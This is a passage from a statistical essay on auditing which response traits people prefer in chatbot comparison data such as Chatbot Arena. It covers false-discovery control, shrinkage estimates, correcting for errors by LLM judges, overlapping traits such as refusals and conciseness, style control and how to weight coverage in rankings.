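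A less strict approach controls the **false discovery rate**, the expected share of false positives among the traits that pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with a limit of k × 0.05/40. The limit rises from 0.00125 for the first trait to 0.025 for the twentieth. The method accepts every trait up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit.

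Hämäläinen and Webb suggest Bonferroni-style control when a false discovery would be intolerable, as with a new medical treatment, and false-discovery control for exploratory work. Most audits are exploratory. On Arena, the choice of method mainly affects common traits with tiny effects. For example, using more personal pronouns has a strength of −0.03 across about 4,800 comparisons, which fails the Bonferroni limit but would probably pass under false-discovery control.

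Three refinements from pattern discovery are more useful for rare traits.

- **Leaving out untestable traits.** A trait that applies to nine comparisons can't reach a p-value of 0.00125 even if it wins all nine. It can't produce a false positive either, so an auditor can leave it out of the count. Suppose a tool proposes 400 principles and only 40 of them apply to ten or more comparisons. The auditor can then divide by 40 instead of 400. The number of comparisons has to decide which principles to leave out, not the number of wins.
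- **Dividing the 5% unequally.** An auditor could reserve half of it for the six safety traits on the Feedback Forensics list. A safety trait with 70 comparisons would then need 47 wins instead of 49, which is only a small gain.
- **Layered thresholds.** Geoffrey Webb proposed dividing the 5% equally between levels of complexity, so that simple patterns face a looser test. If an auditor tests 40 single traits and all 780 pairs of traits, each single trait gets a limit of 0.000625. An ordinary Bonferroni correction for all 820 tests would make that limit ten times as strict.

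None of these methods limits the risk of missing a real effect. On Arena, "reinforces user's anger more" has a strength of +0.20, but it applies to fewer than 50 comparisons, so the margin is at least ±0.27. The toolkit greys out the result, but the data are consistent with either indifference to the trait or a fairly strong preference for it among Arena's visitors.

### Why the top of a ranking is inflated

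A trait's measured strength can be too high even when the trait passes a strict test. For example, a trait with 70 comparisons and a true strength of 0.3 passes the Bonferroni limit only if its measured strength is at least 0.40. This happens in about 23% of samples, and in those samples the measured strength averages about 0.45. Anyone who reads only the significant results will therefore overestimate the trait's strength by about half.

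Ranking traits has the same effect, even without a test. If ten traits all have a true strength of 0.5 and 70 comparisons each, the highest measured strength averages about 0.66. A new set of votes on that trait would give 0.5 on average.

Chance exaggerates measured strength most for rare traits. If 40 traits had no effect and each had 70 comparisons, the largest measured strength in either direction would typically be about 0.29. With 7,082 comparisons each, it would be about 0.03. Ranking by strength alone therefore tends to put a rare trait first partly because it is rare.

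Webb's remedy is to hold out part of the data. The auditor looks for traits in the rest, picks the most promising ones and measures them again in the held-out part. The second measurement is free of the inflation because the held-out votes had no influence on the selection. The correction for multiple tests also only has to count the traits that were measured again.

The drawback of holding out data is a smaller sample. *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining* (2011) notes that halving the data makes some true rules undetectable. On Arena, halving the data would leave about 35 comparisons for offensiveness and widen its margin from ±0.16 to ±0.22. Holding out data makes most sense when a tool discovers traits automatically or when new votes are cheap. An auditor with a fixed list of traits and 70 relevant comparisons probably has too little data to hold any out.

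### Shrinking small samples towards zero

Shrinkage uses all the data and doesn't need a cut-off. It adds imaginary comparisons to each trait, split evenly between wins and losses. These make little difference to the estimate for a trait with thousands of real comparisons, but they strongly pull the estimate towards zero for a trait with only a few.

Programs that learn rules from data have used two versions since around 1990. The **Laplace estimate** adds one win and one loss. The **m-estimate**, from Bojan Cestnik, adds m comparisons and divides them according to the base rate, which here is one half. Agreement becomes (W + m/2) / (W + L + m), where W is wins and L is losses, and strength becomes

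(W − L) / (W + L + m)

The Laplace estimate is the case where m = 2. The table shows how different values of m affect the estimates for three Arena traits and an invented one.

| Trait | Raw strength | m = 2 | m = 10 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented trait (3 wins out of 3) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| More offensive | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Refuses to answer | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.74 | −0.70 |
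| More structured formatting | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

We can use the data to choose a value for m. If most traits in a dataset have weak effects, a strong result from a small sample is more likely to be luck, so m should be large. If the prior is a bell-like beta distribution centred on one half, the average squared strength is 1/(m + 1). The average square of the 40 published strengths on Arena is about 0.09, so m is about 10. The best estimate for offensiveness is then 0.65, with a range of roughly 0.5 to 0.8. The invented trait falls just below formatting.

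The six safety traits have much larger strengths than the rest, which could justify calculating m from them alone. That gives an m of about 2, which means less shrinkage and leaves offensiveness at 0.72. But choosing that group after seeing the results would bring back some of the selection problem. Offensiveness ranks above formatting with either choice, since formatting would overtake it only if m were above 150.

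Shrinkage also changes how coverage counts. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by N gives

r × s / (r + m/N)

The score is almost equal to s when coverage is far above m/N and almost proportional to r × s when coverage is far below it, so the coverage exponent goes from near 0 to near 1 as coverage falls. With m = 10 and 10,000 comparisons, the turning point is a coverage of 0.1%, or 10 comparisons, so coverage matters only for traits with a few dozen comparisons or fewer. It matters less as the dataset grows. If an auditor weights by coverage only because rare traits are noisy, shrinkage deals with the noise directly and barely changes the scores of other traits.

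### The same problem in political speeches

Political scientists have the same difficulty when they look for words that distinguish two parties. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, compared scoring methods on US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000, and judged each method by whether its top words made sense.

Subtracting one party's rate of using a word from the other's, a measure much like r × s, put common words such as "to" and "the" at the top. The logarithm of the odds ratio, which doesn't account for how common a word is, ranked obscure words highest, including stems of "bankruptcy" and "Chinese". Adding half a use to each count avoided infinite scores but left the obscure words on top. A small m would likewise leave very rare traits on top in an audit with many of them.

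Monroe and colleagues got much better lists by dividing the log-odds ratio by its standard error. Republicans' top words now concerned babies and the details of the procedure, while Democrats' concerned women and their right to choose. To remove the common words that remained, they added imaginary uses of each word in proportion to its frequency in Senate speeches on all topics. "The", "of" and "be" then dropped out of the Republican top 20, and words such as "infant" and "brutal" entered it.

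For a single trait, the preference-data version of the score is

ln((W + m/2) / (L + m/2)) / √(1/(W + m/2) + 1/(L + m/2))

With m = 10, the score is about 20 for formatting, 19 for factual correctness, −17 for refusals, 16 for verbosity and 5 for offensiveness. This order is close to the one at a coverage exponent of one half. In both cases, the score measures the strength of the evidence for a preference rather than the preference's size, and offensiveness comes last. The shrunken strength is a better measure of how much a trait matters where it applies.

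Copying the word-frequency prior wouldn't help either, because giving each trait imaginary comparisons in proportion to its coverage would shrink every strength by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. An audit should instead give every trait the same number of imaginary comparisons.

### What judge errors do to each score

Intervals and shrinkage don't account for mistakes a judge may make in the trait votes. Different mistakes affect strength and coverage-weighted strength differently.

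Suppose the responses in 40 of 10,000 comparisons really differ in offensiveness, with a strength of 0.9. The judge finds all 40 but also flags 30 comparisons where neither response is more offensive. Annotators decide those 30 for other reasons, so their choices split evenly. The table shows what an auditor would measure on average in this case and under two other kinds of error.

| Judge's votes | Comparisons | Strength | Coverage-weighted strength |
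|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 40 | 0.90 | 0.0036 |
| 30 false flags, decided at chance | 70 | 0.51 | 0.0036 |
| 15 true cases missed at random | 25 | 0.90 | 0.0023 |
| Wrong response chosen in 5 of the 40 | 40 | 0.68 | 0.0027 |

False flags have the same effect as a more lenient judge: they reduce strength but not coverage-weighted strength. Missed cases reduce coverage-weighted strength but leave strength unchanged. Choosing the wrong response reduces both, since each mistake usually turns a win into a loss. If the judge picks the wrong response in a share e of cases, both scores are multiplied by 1 − 2e.

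A judge that wrongly flags only 0.3% of the 9,960 comparisons without the trait will produce about 30 false flags. The same error rate would hardly matter for a trait as common as formatting.

The published figures show that random mistakes by the judge can't explain why offensiveness looks so strong. Offensiveness won 52 more comparisons than it lost, and each true case can add at most one net win. If false flags split evenly between wins and losses, at least 52 of the 70 flagged comparisons must be real and at most 18 false. The true strength would then be between 0.74 and 1, apart from sampling error.

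A judge's mistakes could raise coverage-weighted strength if they correlate with people's preferences. For example, if the judge tends to flag blunt answers as offensive, and visitors like blunt answers, the false flags add more wins than losses. Misses may not be random either. A judge that overlooks mild rudeness will mostly find severe cases, which people may feel more strongly about.

### How well the judge matched people

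Feedback Forensics checks its judge mainly against the two developers' own labels for 101 Arena comparisons. They labelled ten traits, the five most and five least encouraged in an earlier run with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini.

Findeis and colleagues combined two developers' labels into one reference label by treating a trait as applicable if at least one developer did, unless the two picked different responses. This removes the comparisons where the developers disagree most directly, so the reference labels are probably easier to match than either developer's own.

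The study has almost no data on rare traits. The published agreement and kappa imply that both developers thought refusals applied in only three comparisons, so their perfect agreement on direction is based on just those three. They both thought that following the requested format applied in two, and they agreed on the direction in one of them. Offensiveness wasn't among the ten traits, and at 0.7% coverage, a sample of 101 comparisons would be expected to contain less than one case of it.

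Agreement on whether a trait applies also depends on its wording. The judge matched the reference labels on whether the trait applied 82% of the time for verbosity but only 59% for conciseness. On the full Arena sample, it found a difference in verbosity in 96% of pairs and in conciseness in 47%. The strengths are similar in size, at +0.16 for verbosity and −0.20 for conciseness, but the coverage-weighted scores are +0.16 and −0.09. An auditor who ranked by coverage-weighted strength would think visitors care much less about conciseness than about verbosity, mainly because the judge applied the two words differently.

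Asking the judge three times and accepting only unanimous votes raised its agreement with people on direction from 88% to 95%. Its agreement on whether a trait applies, which was already lower, stayed at 80%.

Findeis and colleagues also compared their judge with Claude-Haiku-4.5, using answers from ten newer models, each paired with an answer from GPT-4o. Where both judges found a significant difference between the models, they agreed on its direction 95.5% of the time. In one of the exceptions, Gemini-2.5-Pro was more polite than GPT-4o according to the Gemini judge (a coverage-weighted strength of +0.47) but less polite according to Claude (−0.22). The test is uninformative about offensiveness, because the developers had filtered out offensive prompts and the Gemini judge found that the trait applied to none of the 4,971 comparisons.

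For WIMHF, Movva and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction when they test whether a judge's votes correlate with each feature. If the correction counts all 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 across the 300 test pairs is enough to pass, so a passing description could account for as little as 3% of the variation in the feature. The test filters out meaningless descriptions, but passing it doesn't guarantee that a description is accurate.

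### Correcting for judge errors

Recent work on language models as judges offers ways to correct the figures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. It needs two rates from a set of human labels. Sensitivity (q₁) is the share of true cases that the judge detects, and specificity (q₀) is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves out. If the judge reports a rate p, the corrected rate is

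(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overestimates low rates and underestimates high ones. They also give intervals that account for the uncertainty from the human labels. In one of their examples, with a reported rate of 30%, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide.

The formula applies directly to coverage, but it becomes unreliable for rare traits. The judge's labels give a coverage of 0.7% for offensiveness. If the judge detects 90% of true cases and has a specificity of 99.7%, the corrected coverage is 0.45%. At a specificity of 99.5% it is 0.22%, at 99.3% it is zero, and at 99% it is negative. To know the coverage to within 0.1 percentage points, an auditor would need about 11,500 human labels on comparisons without the trait, which is more than the whole sample.

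The equivalent correction for strength is to divide by 1 − 2e, which assumes that the judge's mistakes about direction are unrelated to the annotator's choice. This assumption can fail badly. On factual correctness, the judge matched people on direction 64% of the time, so 1 − 2e is 0.28. Dividing the measured strength of 0.35 by 0.28 gives 1.25, which is impossible. The 64% comes from few comparisons, so it may be too low. Alternatively, the judge's mistakes may favour answers that visitors like for other reasons, such as length or layout. This problem of overlapping traits needs separate treatment.

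The denominator in the formula, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the corrected rate's sampling distribution, assuming that J isn't zero and that the human labels come from a separate sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the correction becomes unstable well before J reaches zero, because any calibration error grows in proportion to 1/J.

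Fiedler's main warning is against measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them to compare models, because the judge may be much better at grading one model than another. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Reusing error rates can even reverse the sign of a difference while the interval suggests high confidence. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

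The same could happen when auditors compare datasets. The human study for Feedback Forensics used only Arena comparisons, so correcting PRISM results with its error rates would assume that the judge recognises refusals equally well in both datasets. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each group and reporting the difference with its interval.

Researchers differ on which correction to use. Fiedler's simulations favour PPI++, which starts from the average of the human labels and uses the judge's votes to refine it. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula, because methods like PPI++ can become biased when the labelled sample differs from the rest of the data. For a trait at 0.7% coverage, the choice hardly matters, because a random sample of a few hundred comparisons would contain only one or two true cases, too few for either method.

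A person can instead read all 70 flagged comparisons, remove the false flags and correct the wrong directions, which should take no more than a day. The auditor can then recalculate strength from the remaining cases. Finding the missed cases is much harder. If someone reads 300 unflagged comparisons and finds no offensive ones, up to 1% of the unflagged comparisons could still be offensive. In a dataset of 10,000, that is about 99 cases, more than the 70 the judge flagged.

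## Which of several overlapping traits deserves the credit?

All the scores so far treat each trait as if it were the only difference between two responses. But traits overlap, so a choice that depended only on accuracy can also count as a win for verbosity, as in the example about South Africa's president.

To see how much traits overlap, Findeis and colleagues compared the judge's votes for each pair of traits on Arena. They report how consistently the votes for the two traits select the same response, and a **relevance overlap**, which is the number of comparisons where both traits apply divided by the number where at least one does. In these votes, the more concise response tends to be the less verbose one, the response with a more avoidant tone tends to be the one that refuses, and the more factually correct response tends to be more formatted, more verbose and more confident, and to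 include more examples.

Findeis and colleagues warn that the judge's biases may exaggerate the links with factual correctness. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) reports that language-model judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. People can make a similar mistake. When Wu and Aji collected ratings of deliberately flawed answers for *Style Over Substance*, answers with factual errors scored higher than those that were too short or ungrammatical.

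### Refusals and the dislike of concise answers

A rare trait can produce much of a common trait's score. On Arena, "is more concise" has a coverage of 0.47 and a strength of −0.20, so in 10,000 comparisons the more concise response loses about 940 more times than it wins. Refusals have a coverage of 0.07 and a strength of −0.75, so over the same number of comparisons they lose about 525 more times than they win.

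Many refusals are only a sentence or two long. Suppose the refusing response is always the more concise one. Then the 700 comparisons with a refusal are among the 4,700 where conciseness applies, and we can separate them from the rest.

| Comparisons where one response is more concise | Number | Net votes against it | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concise response refuses | 700 | 525 | −0.75 |
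| Refusal does not separate the responses | 4,000 | 415 | −0.10 |
| All | 4,700 | 940 | −0.20 |

Refusals would account for 56% of the apparent dislike of concise answers. In the other 4,000 comparisons, the concise response would win about 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected if people had no preference.

The 56% is an upper bound if concise refusals don't lose more often than other refusals. Some refusals include a lecture and are longer than the competing answer. Findeis and colleagues have published the judge's votes, so anyone could test the bound by counting the refusals that the judge also marked as more concise and recalculating the strength of conciseness without them.

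Movva and colleagues ran a similar check on a different trait. Arena's users disliked responses that avoid sexual descriptions (a win-rate change of −14%), which could have simply reflected a dislike of refusals. When the researchers removed every comparison in which either response explicitly refused (8.8% of the data), the effect did not change.

Overlap of this kind can distort a coverage-weighted ranking. Conciseness scores −0.094 and refusals −0.053, so conciseness looks like the bigger problem even if refusals cause most of its negative score. An auditor could easily miss the connection in the relevance overlap too, because conciseness applies to so many other comparisons that the overlap can't exceed 700/4,700, or 0.15, and Findeis and colleagues use bold type only for pairs above 0.2. An auditor should also check how often the common trait applies in the rarer trait's comparisons,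 which in this example is 100% of the time.

### Rules that must improve on simpler ones

Data miners first met this problem when their searches returned too many long rules. If people who buy butter usually buy bread, then people who buy butter and salt usually do too, and the longer rule adds nothing. *Constraint-Based Rule Mining in Large, Dense Databases* (Bayardo, Agrawal and Gunopulos, 2000) therefore requires a minimum **improvement**. A rule's improvement is its confidence minus the highest confidence of any simpler version, made by dropping one or more conditions. Geoffrey Webb calls a rule **productive** if its improvement is above zero, and tests whether the improvement could be due to chance.

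In the example above, the rules "if a response refuses and is more concise, it loses" and "if a response refuses, it loses" both have a confidence of 87.5%. The improvement is zero, so the test removes the longer rule. It keeps "if a response is more concise, it loses", because the only simpler version has no conditions and a confidence of 50%. Improvement tests remove rules that are too specific, so they don't address the possibility that the conciseness rule is too general.

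Hämäläinen and Webb (2017) deal with both cases in *Specious rules*. They call a rule **specious** if its association disappears or reverses once the data are split by the condition of another rule. To test conciseness this way, we would look separately at comparisons with and without a refusal. If the refusing response is always the concise one, the comparisons with a refusal can't separate the two traits. In the other 4,000 comparisons, conciseness still has 415 net votes against it, over six standard errors from zero, so the rule isn't specious even in this extreme case. It would stay on the list with its full score of −0.20, because the test only keeps or drops rules and can't show that half of a score comes from another trait.

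Hämäläinen and Webb found that this problem varied widely across eight benchmark datasets. In four of them, over 90% of the 1,000 top-ranked rules were specious, while two had none. There is no obvious way to guess how common specious rules would be in preference data.

They also prove that if an analyst ranks rules by a suitable measure, such as mutual information, only a higher-ranked rule can make another one specious. The same holds approximately for chi-square in large samples. On Arena, refusals have a chi-square of 394 and conciseness 188, so an auditor working down that list would check whether refusals explain conciseness. In a ranking by coverage-weighted strength, conciseness comes first, so the auditor would never make that check. With 40 traits there are only 780 pairs, so an auditor can skip the ranking and test each pair in both directions.

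Some ways of removing redundancy would drop the wrong trait. Kannan and Bhaskaran chose representative rules by picking the rule that accounts for the most records, deleting those records and repeating until almost none were left. On Arena, this procedure would pick verbosity first, which has about 5,570 wins. If refusals are always the shorter response, those wins would include nearly all of the roughly 612 comparisons in which a refusal lost, and the procedure would then discard refusals as redundant.

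### Several traits in one regression

A regression can estimate how much each trait matters when the others are equal. The usual form for preference data is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the first response wins, each z is a trait vote (1, −1 or 0, as before), and each b is a coefficient. A coefficient corresponds to an agreement of 1 / (1 + e^−b), which converts to a strength in the usual way.

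In the extreme case where every refusal is the more concise response, the coefficient for conciseness is −0.21, estimated from the 4,000 comparisons without a refusal. In comparisons with a refusal, the coefficients for conciseness and refusal must add up to ln(0.125/0.875), or −1.95, so the refusal coefficient is −1.74.

| Trait | Strength alone | Strength in the regression | Regression strength × coverage |
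|---|---|---|---|
| Is more concise | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.049 |
| Refuses to answer | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.049 |

The strength of conciseness halves, while refusals lose very little. The two traits now tie even when coverage counts in full.

A coefficient measures only strength, so it would stay the same if a trait applied half as often but mattered just as much when it did. Coverage affects the margin of error instead. On its own, offensiveness has a coefficient of 1.90 ± 0.70 on Arena, while formatting has 0.49 ± 0.05. An auditor who wants coverage to count has to multiply the coefficient by it afterwards. Standardising the votes first, as WIMHF does, brings in the square root of coverage.

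Overlap widens the margins of error. The standard error grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in one trait's votes that the other traits can predict. If an auditor adds a second formatting trait whose votes correlate at 0.99 with the original ones, the standard error grows about sevenfold, and the margin for formatting goes from ±0.05 to ±0.34. Two strong traits can then both appear insignificant, although their combined effect is as clear as before.

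If the votes are identical, the data determine only the sum of the two coefficients. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, would split the 0.49 evenly, giving each trait about 0.25. Lasso, which tends to set coefficients to zero, may keep only one of the two, chosen more or less arbitrarily. Either way, the result depends on how many versions of a trait are on the list.

Overlapping traits are hardest to separate when they are rare. "Includes inappropriate language" has a strength of 0.70 on Arena, and both its strength and the number of comparisons it applies to are close to those of offensiveness. If the two traits shared 60 of offensiveness's 70 comparisons and pointed the same way each time, a regression could separate them only by using the few comparisons where just one applies. An auditor would do better to merge the two and report a single strength. Merging makes sense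 when two traits point the same way and apply to mostly the same comparisons. Refusals and conciseness would meet only the first condition, so they should stay separate.

WIMHF doesn't split credit between features because it fits a separate regression for each. But these regressions account only for overlap with length, so Movva and colleagues had to check the effect of refusals separately.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

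Chatbot Arena's leaderboard has the same problem with models instead of traits. A model may rank highly because its answers are good, or because they are long and well formatted. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) adds style to the Bradley–Terry regression behind the rankings. The analysis first appeared in 2024 as *Does style matter?* on the blog of LMSYS, the research group that started the site.

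Li and colleagues added four coefficients, one each for differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. They divided the difference in length by the total length of both answers, because 20 extra tokens (word fragments) matter more in a short answer. The result is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

With these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

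Length had by far the largest style coefficient, and Li and colleagues describe the effects of formatting as second order. This seems to conflict with WIMHF, where Markdown formatting raises the win rate by 19 percentage points at equal length. Part of the explanation may be that style control splits formatting into three overlapping features, while WIMHF combines headings, lists and bold text into one. Style control also adjusts for which models wrote the answers. If a model formats nearly all its answers heavily, the regression has little basis for separating the effect of formatting from the effect of the model's other qualities.

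### Simpson's paradox and prompt topics

In **Simpson's paradox**, an association that holds in every subgroup of the data reverses when the subgroups are combined. Hämäläinen and Webb give the standard medical example. Patients who received a new treatment recovered more often overall, but treated men recovered less often than untreated men, and treated women less often than untreated women. Men were more likely both to receive the treatment and to recover.

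Prompt topics can't cause such a reversal for a single trait in a single preference dataset. The paradox requires the third variable to be associated with the outcome, as sex was with recovery, but the base rate is one half in every topic. A trait's overall strength is therefore an average of its strengths in each topic, weighted by the number of comparisons where the trait applies, so a trait with negative strength in every topic also has negative strength overall.

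The paradox can return when an auditor compares two datasets. The figures below are invented.

| Refusals of… | Dataset A: comparisons | Dataset A: strength | Dataset B: comparisons | Dataset B: strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful requests | 200 | −0.30 | 800 | −0.40 |
| ordinary requests | 800 | −0.80 | 200 | −0.90 |
| all requests | 1,000 | −0.70 | 1,000 | −0.50 |

Dataset B's annotators dislike refusals more in both rows, yet they appear to mind refusals less in the overall figures. The gap between the real datasets, Arena (−0.75) and PRISM (−0.33), could partly arise in the same way, since people may find refusals more reasonable on PRISM's controversial topics. To check, an auditor could calculate strength within each topic and average the results using the same topic weights for both datasets. Findeis and colleagues already label the topic of each Arena conversation, but PRISM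 would need matching labels.

Even without a reversal, an overall figure can mislead us about what people want. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasise environmental sustainability have a win-rate change of −34%. After reading the comparisons, Movva and colleagues think this is probably because sustainability had little to do with the prompts. They doubt that the annotators were hostile to environmentalism, since 75% of them identify as centrist or left-leaning. The figure doesn't measure how the same people would judge an answer about sustainability if they had asked for one.

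### When a control removes too much

Whether to control for a trait depends on what the auditor wants to know. In the regression example, the strength for refusals is −0.75 without controlling for conciseness and −0.70 with that control. A developer who wants to know what happens when a chatbot refuses more often should use −0.75, because the refusals will also be short. Someone who wants to know whether people dislike refusals apart from their brevity should use −0.70. The choice matters more for conciseness. A developer who plans to shorten answers without adding refusals should expect an effect closer to −0.10 than to −0.20.

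Controlling for length can also attribute some of the benefit of a good answer to its length. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer longer and can also make it better. Arena later added controls for emojis and sentiment, and warned that a positive tone may also be associated with quality.

It is usually safe to control for something settled before the models wrote their responses, such as the prompt's topic. But controlling for a consequence of the trait removes part of the trait's own effect. Length is often such a consequence, since giving more examples makes a response longer. Movva and colleagues treat their length control as optional, and report that without it, features resembling length show up among the preferences.

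Controls can also fail because the judge confuses two traits. The judge's 64% match with people on factual correctness is what we would expect if it could identify the right answer in 28% of cases and guessed in the rest. Suppose its guesses always favour the response with more structured formatting, and that formatting is unrelated to accuracy. Arena's visitors prefer structured formatting with a strength of 0.24, so the guesses would contribute 0.72 × 0.24, or 0.17, to the measured strength of factual correctness. The other 0.18 would come from the 28% of cases where the judge could identify the answer, which implies a true strength of about 0.63. This is at least possible, unlike the 1.25 we got by assuming that the judge's mistakes were random.

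A regression would not recover the true figures. If the two effects add up, a linear regression on both sets of votes gives about 0.37 for factual correctness and almost zero for formatting, instead of 0.63 and 0.24. Formatting gets almost no credit because the judge has already counted it as accuracy. More votes from the same judge would only make the wrong figures more precise. An auditor would need a separate measure of accuracy, such as human fact-checks, or an experiment that changes only the formatting. Li and colleagues hope to run randomised trials on length and formatting.

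## Which balance has worked best when tested?

Even with accurate votes and credit divided fairly between traits, an auditor has to decide how much coverage should count in a ranking. Data miners have tested this choice in two main ways. Some built classifiers with different measures and compared how well the classifiers predicted new data. Others asked experts which rules interested them, then checked which measures had ranked those rules highly.

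### Predicting new data

In *On the quest for optimal rule learning heuristics*, Janssen and Fürnkranz (2009) looked for the coverage exponent in Klösgen's family that produces the most accurate classifier. Their program builds a list of rules one at a time.

1. It starts with a rule that has no conditions and so applies to every example. It tries adding each possible condition, keeps the version with the highest score, and repeats.
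2. When it has no more conditions to add, it puts the highest-scoring version it has seen on the list.
3. It removes the examples that this rule covers and looks for another rule in the rest.

The first step uses the measure under test as its score. Janssen and Fürnkranz tuned the exponent on 27 public datasets, then checked the result on 30 others. Both times, they measured accuracy, the share of examples the finished list classifies correctly, on examples the program had not learned from.

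The best exponent was 0.4323. Accuracy rose as the exponent approached 0.4 and fell once it passed 0.6, and Janssen and Fürnkranz treat 0.4323 as representing a region of good values. The table compares it with precision (also called confidence) and weighted relative accuracy, the two ends of the usual range.

| Measure | ω | Accuracy, 27 tuning datasets | Accuracy, 30 new datasets | Average conditions per rule list, new datasets |
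|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0 | 82.4% | 76.2% | 128 |
| Klösgen's measure, tuned | 0.43 | 84.8% | 78.5% | 62 |
| Weighted relative accuracy | 1 | 82.9% | 75.8% | 12 |

The tuned exponent kept its lead of two to three percentage points on the new datasets, so the lead doesn't come from overfitting the first 27. It may still be due to chance. The tuned measure did better than precision on 22 of the 30 new datasets and worse on 8, which gives a p-value of 0.016 in a sign test (the published table has 0.161, apparently a misprint). It did better than weighted relative accuracy on 19 and worse on 10, a p-value of 0.14. A stricter test that compares all the measures at once showed no significant difference between the tuned measure and either of the other two.

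Two other results also support an exponent of about one half. Correlation, which has roughly that exponent, was the most accurate of the standard measures that needed no tuning, at 77.6% on the new datasets. Wins minus losses, which has an exponent of one on preference data, was the least accurate, at 75.7%. The tuned measure was more accurate than wins minus losses on 23 datasets and less accurate on 7 (p = 0.005).

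The advantage did not fully carry over to other programs. Janssen and Fürnkranz put the tuned measure into CN2 and Ripper, two established rule learners. Compared with each program's own measure, accuracy was 0.3 to 0.4 points higher in CN2 and about a point lower in Ripper. They conclude that the best values depend partly on the program used for tuning.

### Why describing a dataset is different

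A rule learner and an audit use their scores for different purposes, and the reasons the two extremes fail in a rule learner only partly apply to an audit.

Precision fails because the program keeps adding conditions until a rule covers a handful of examples and happens to be right about all of them. Such rules do badly on new data. An auditor with a fixed list of 40 single traits doesn't search for combinations, so much of the case against an exponent of zero doesn't apply. Rare traits are still noisy, but shrinkage can reduce the noise. A tool that proposes hundreds of principles and keeps the best ones is more like the rule learner.

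Weighted relative accuracy fails because it favours broad rules with too many exceptions. Janssen and Fürnkranz explain that later rules can cover the examples an earlier rule misses but can't correct the ones it gets wrong. Accuracy should therefore count for more than coverage in a classifier. Someone who reads only the top five traits in an audit, however, won't learn about the comparisons those traits leave out, which is a reason to give coverage more weight in a summary than in a classifier.

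Janssen and Fürnkranz cite weighted relative accuracy as a measure better suited to description than prediction. The lists it produced averaged 12 conditions on the new datasets, about a fifth as many as the tuned measure's. Someone who wants to understand a dataset might gladly give up 2.6 points of accuracy for shorter lists.

There is also a more basic problem with using accuracy to choose a ranking. Janssen and Fürnkranz tuned several other formulas, and two of them did slightly better than Klösgen's measure on the new datasets. One was the m-estimate, the same formula that shrinks small samples towards the base rate, with m at about 22.5. The other was a "relative cost" measure, which on preference data is proportional to

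0.342 × W − 0.658 × L

where W is wins and L is losses. The table applies all three formulas to the five Arena traits. For refusals, it uses the wording "refuses less", because the formulas give high scores only to traits that win.

| Tuned formula | Accuracy, new datasets | Order of the Arena traits |
|---|---|---|
| Relative cost | 78.9% | Refusals, factual correctness, offensiveness, formatting, verbosity |
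| m-estimate | 78.7% | Refusals, offensiveness, factual correctness, formatting, verbosity |
| Klösgen's measure | 78.5% | Refusals, factual correctness, formatting, verbosity, offensiveness |

All three put refusals first, whereas an exponent of one puts them fourth. But offensiveness ranks anywhere from second place to last place, and a difference of 0.4 points in accuracy is far too small to show which position is right.

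The relative cost measure also shows that a formula that works well for prediction can describe preferences badly. A trait has to win 65.8% of its comparisons to score above zero. Formatting wins 62% and verbosity 58%, so both get negative scores even though Arena's visitors like them. Such scores are reasonable in a classifier, where a rule that is right only 62% of the time may block a better one, but they would be misleading in an audit.

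The tuned m has a different limitation, because its effect depends on the size of the dataset. In one of the tuning datasets, which describes 150 iris flowers, an m of 22.5 halves the score of a rule that covers 15% of the flowers. In 10,000 Arena comparisons, it halves the score only at a coverage of about 0.2%. An auditor who copied the value would get much less shrinkage than the program did on its smaller datasets.

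### Asking experts what interests them

Asking people is the obvious way to learn what they would find worth knowing, which prediction can't determine. Three groups of researchers have done this with rules from medicine, education, public records and shopping.

*Evaluation of Rule Interestingness Measures with a Clinical Dataset on Hepatitis* (Ohsaki, Kitaguchi and colleagues, 2004) compared 39 measures with the judgement of one medical expert. The expert had labelled rules about the course of the disease, finding 12 interesting in a first round and 8 in a second. The researchers ranked the same rules by each measure and gave the top ones as many "interesting" labels as the expert had used. They then scored each measure mainly by how many of its labels matched the expert's.

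Recall, the share of cases with the outcome that a rule covers, was the best match in the first round, followed by kappa, collective strength and Jaccard (a measure of overlap), then chi-square. All five stayed in the top ten in the second round. Precision ranked 19th in the first round and 37th in the second.

At first sight, this is evidence for giving coverage a lot of weight. Recall on preference data is r × a, which is wins divided by all comparisons. Kappa and collective strength would rank traits in the same order as r × s. (This kappa covers every basket, including those where the trait doesn't apply, so it equals r × s, while the kappa in Feedback Forensics equals s.)

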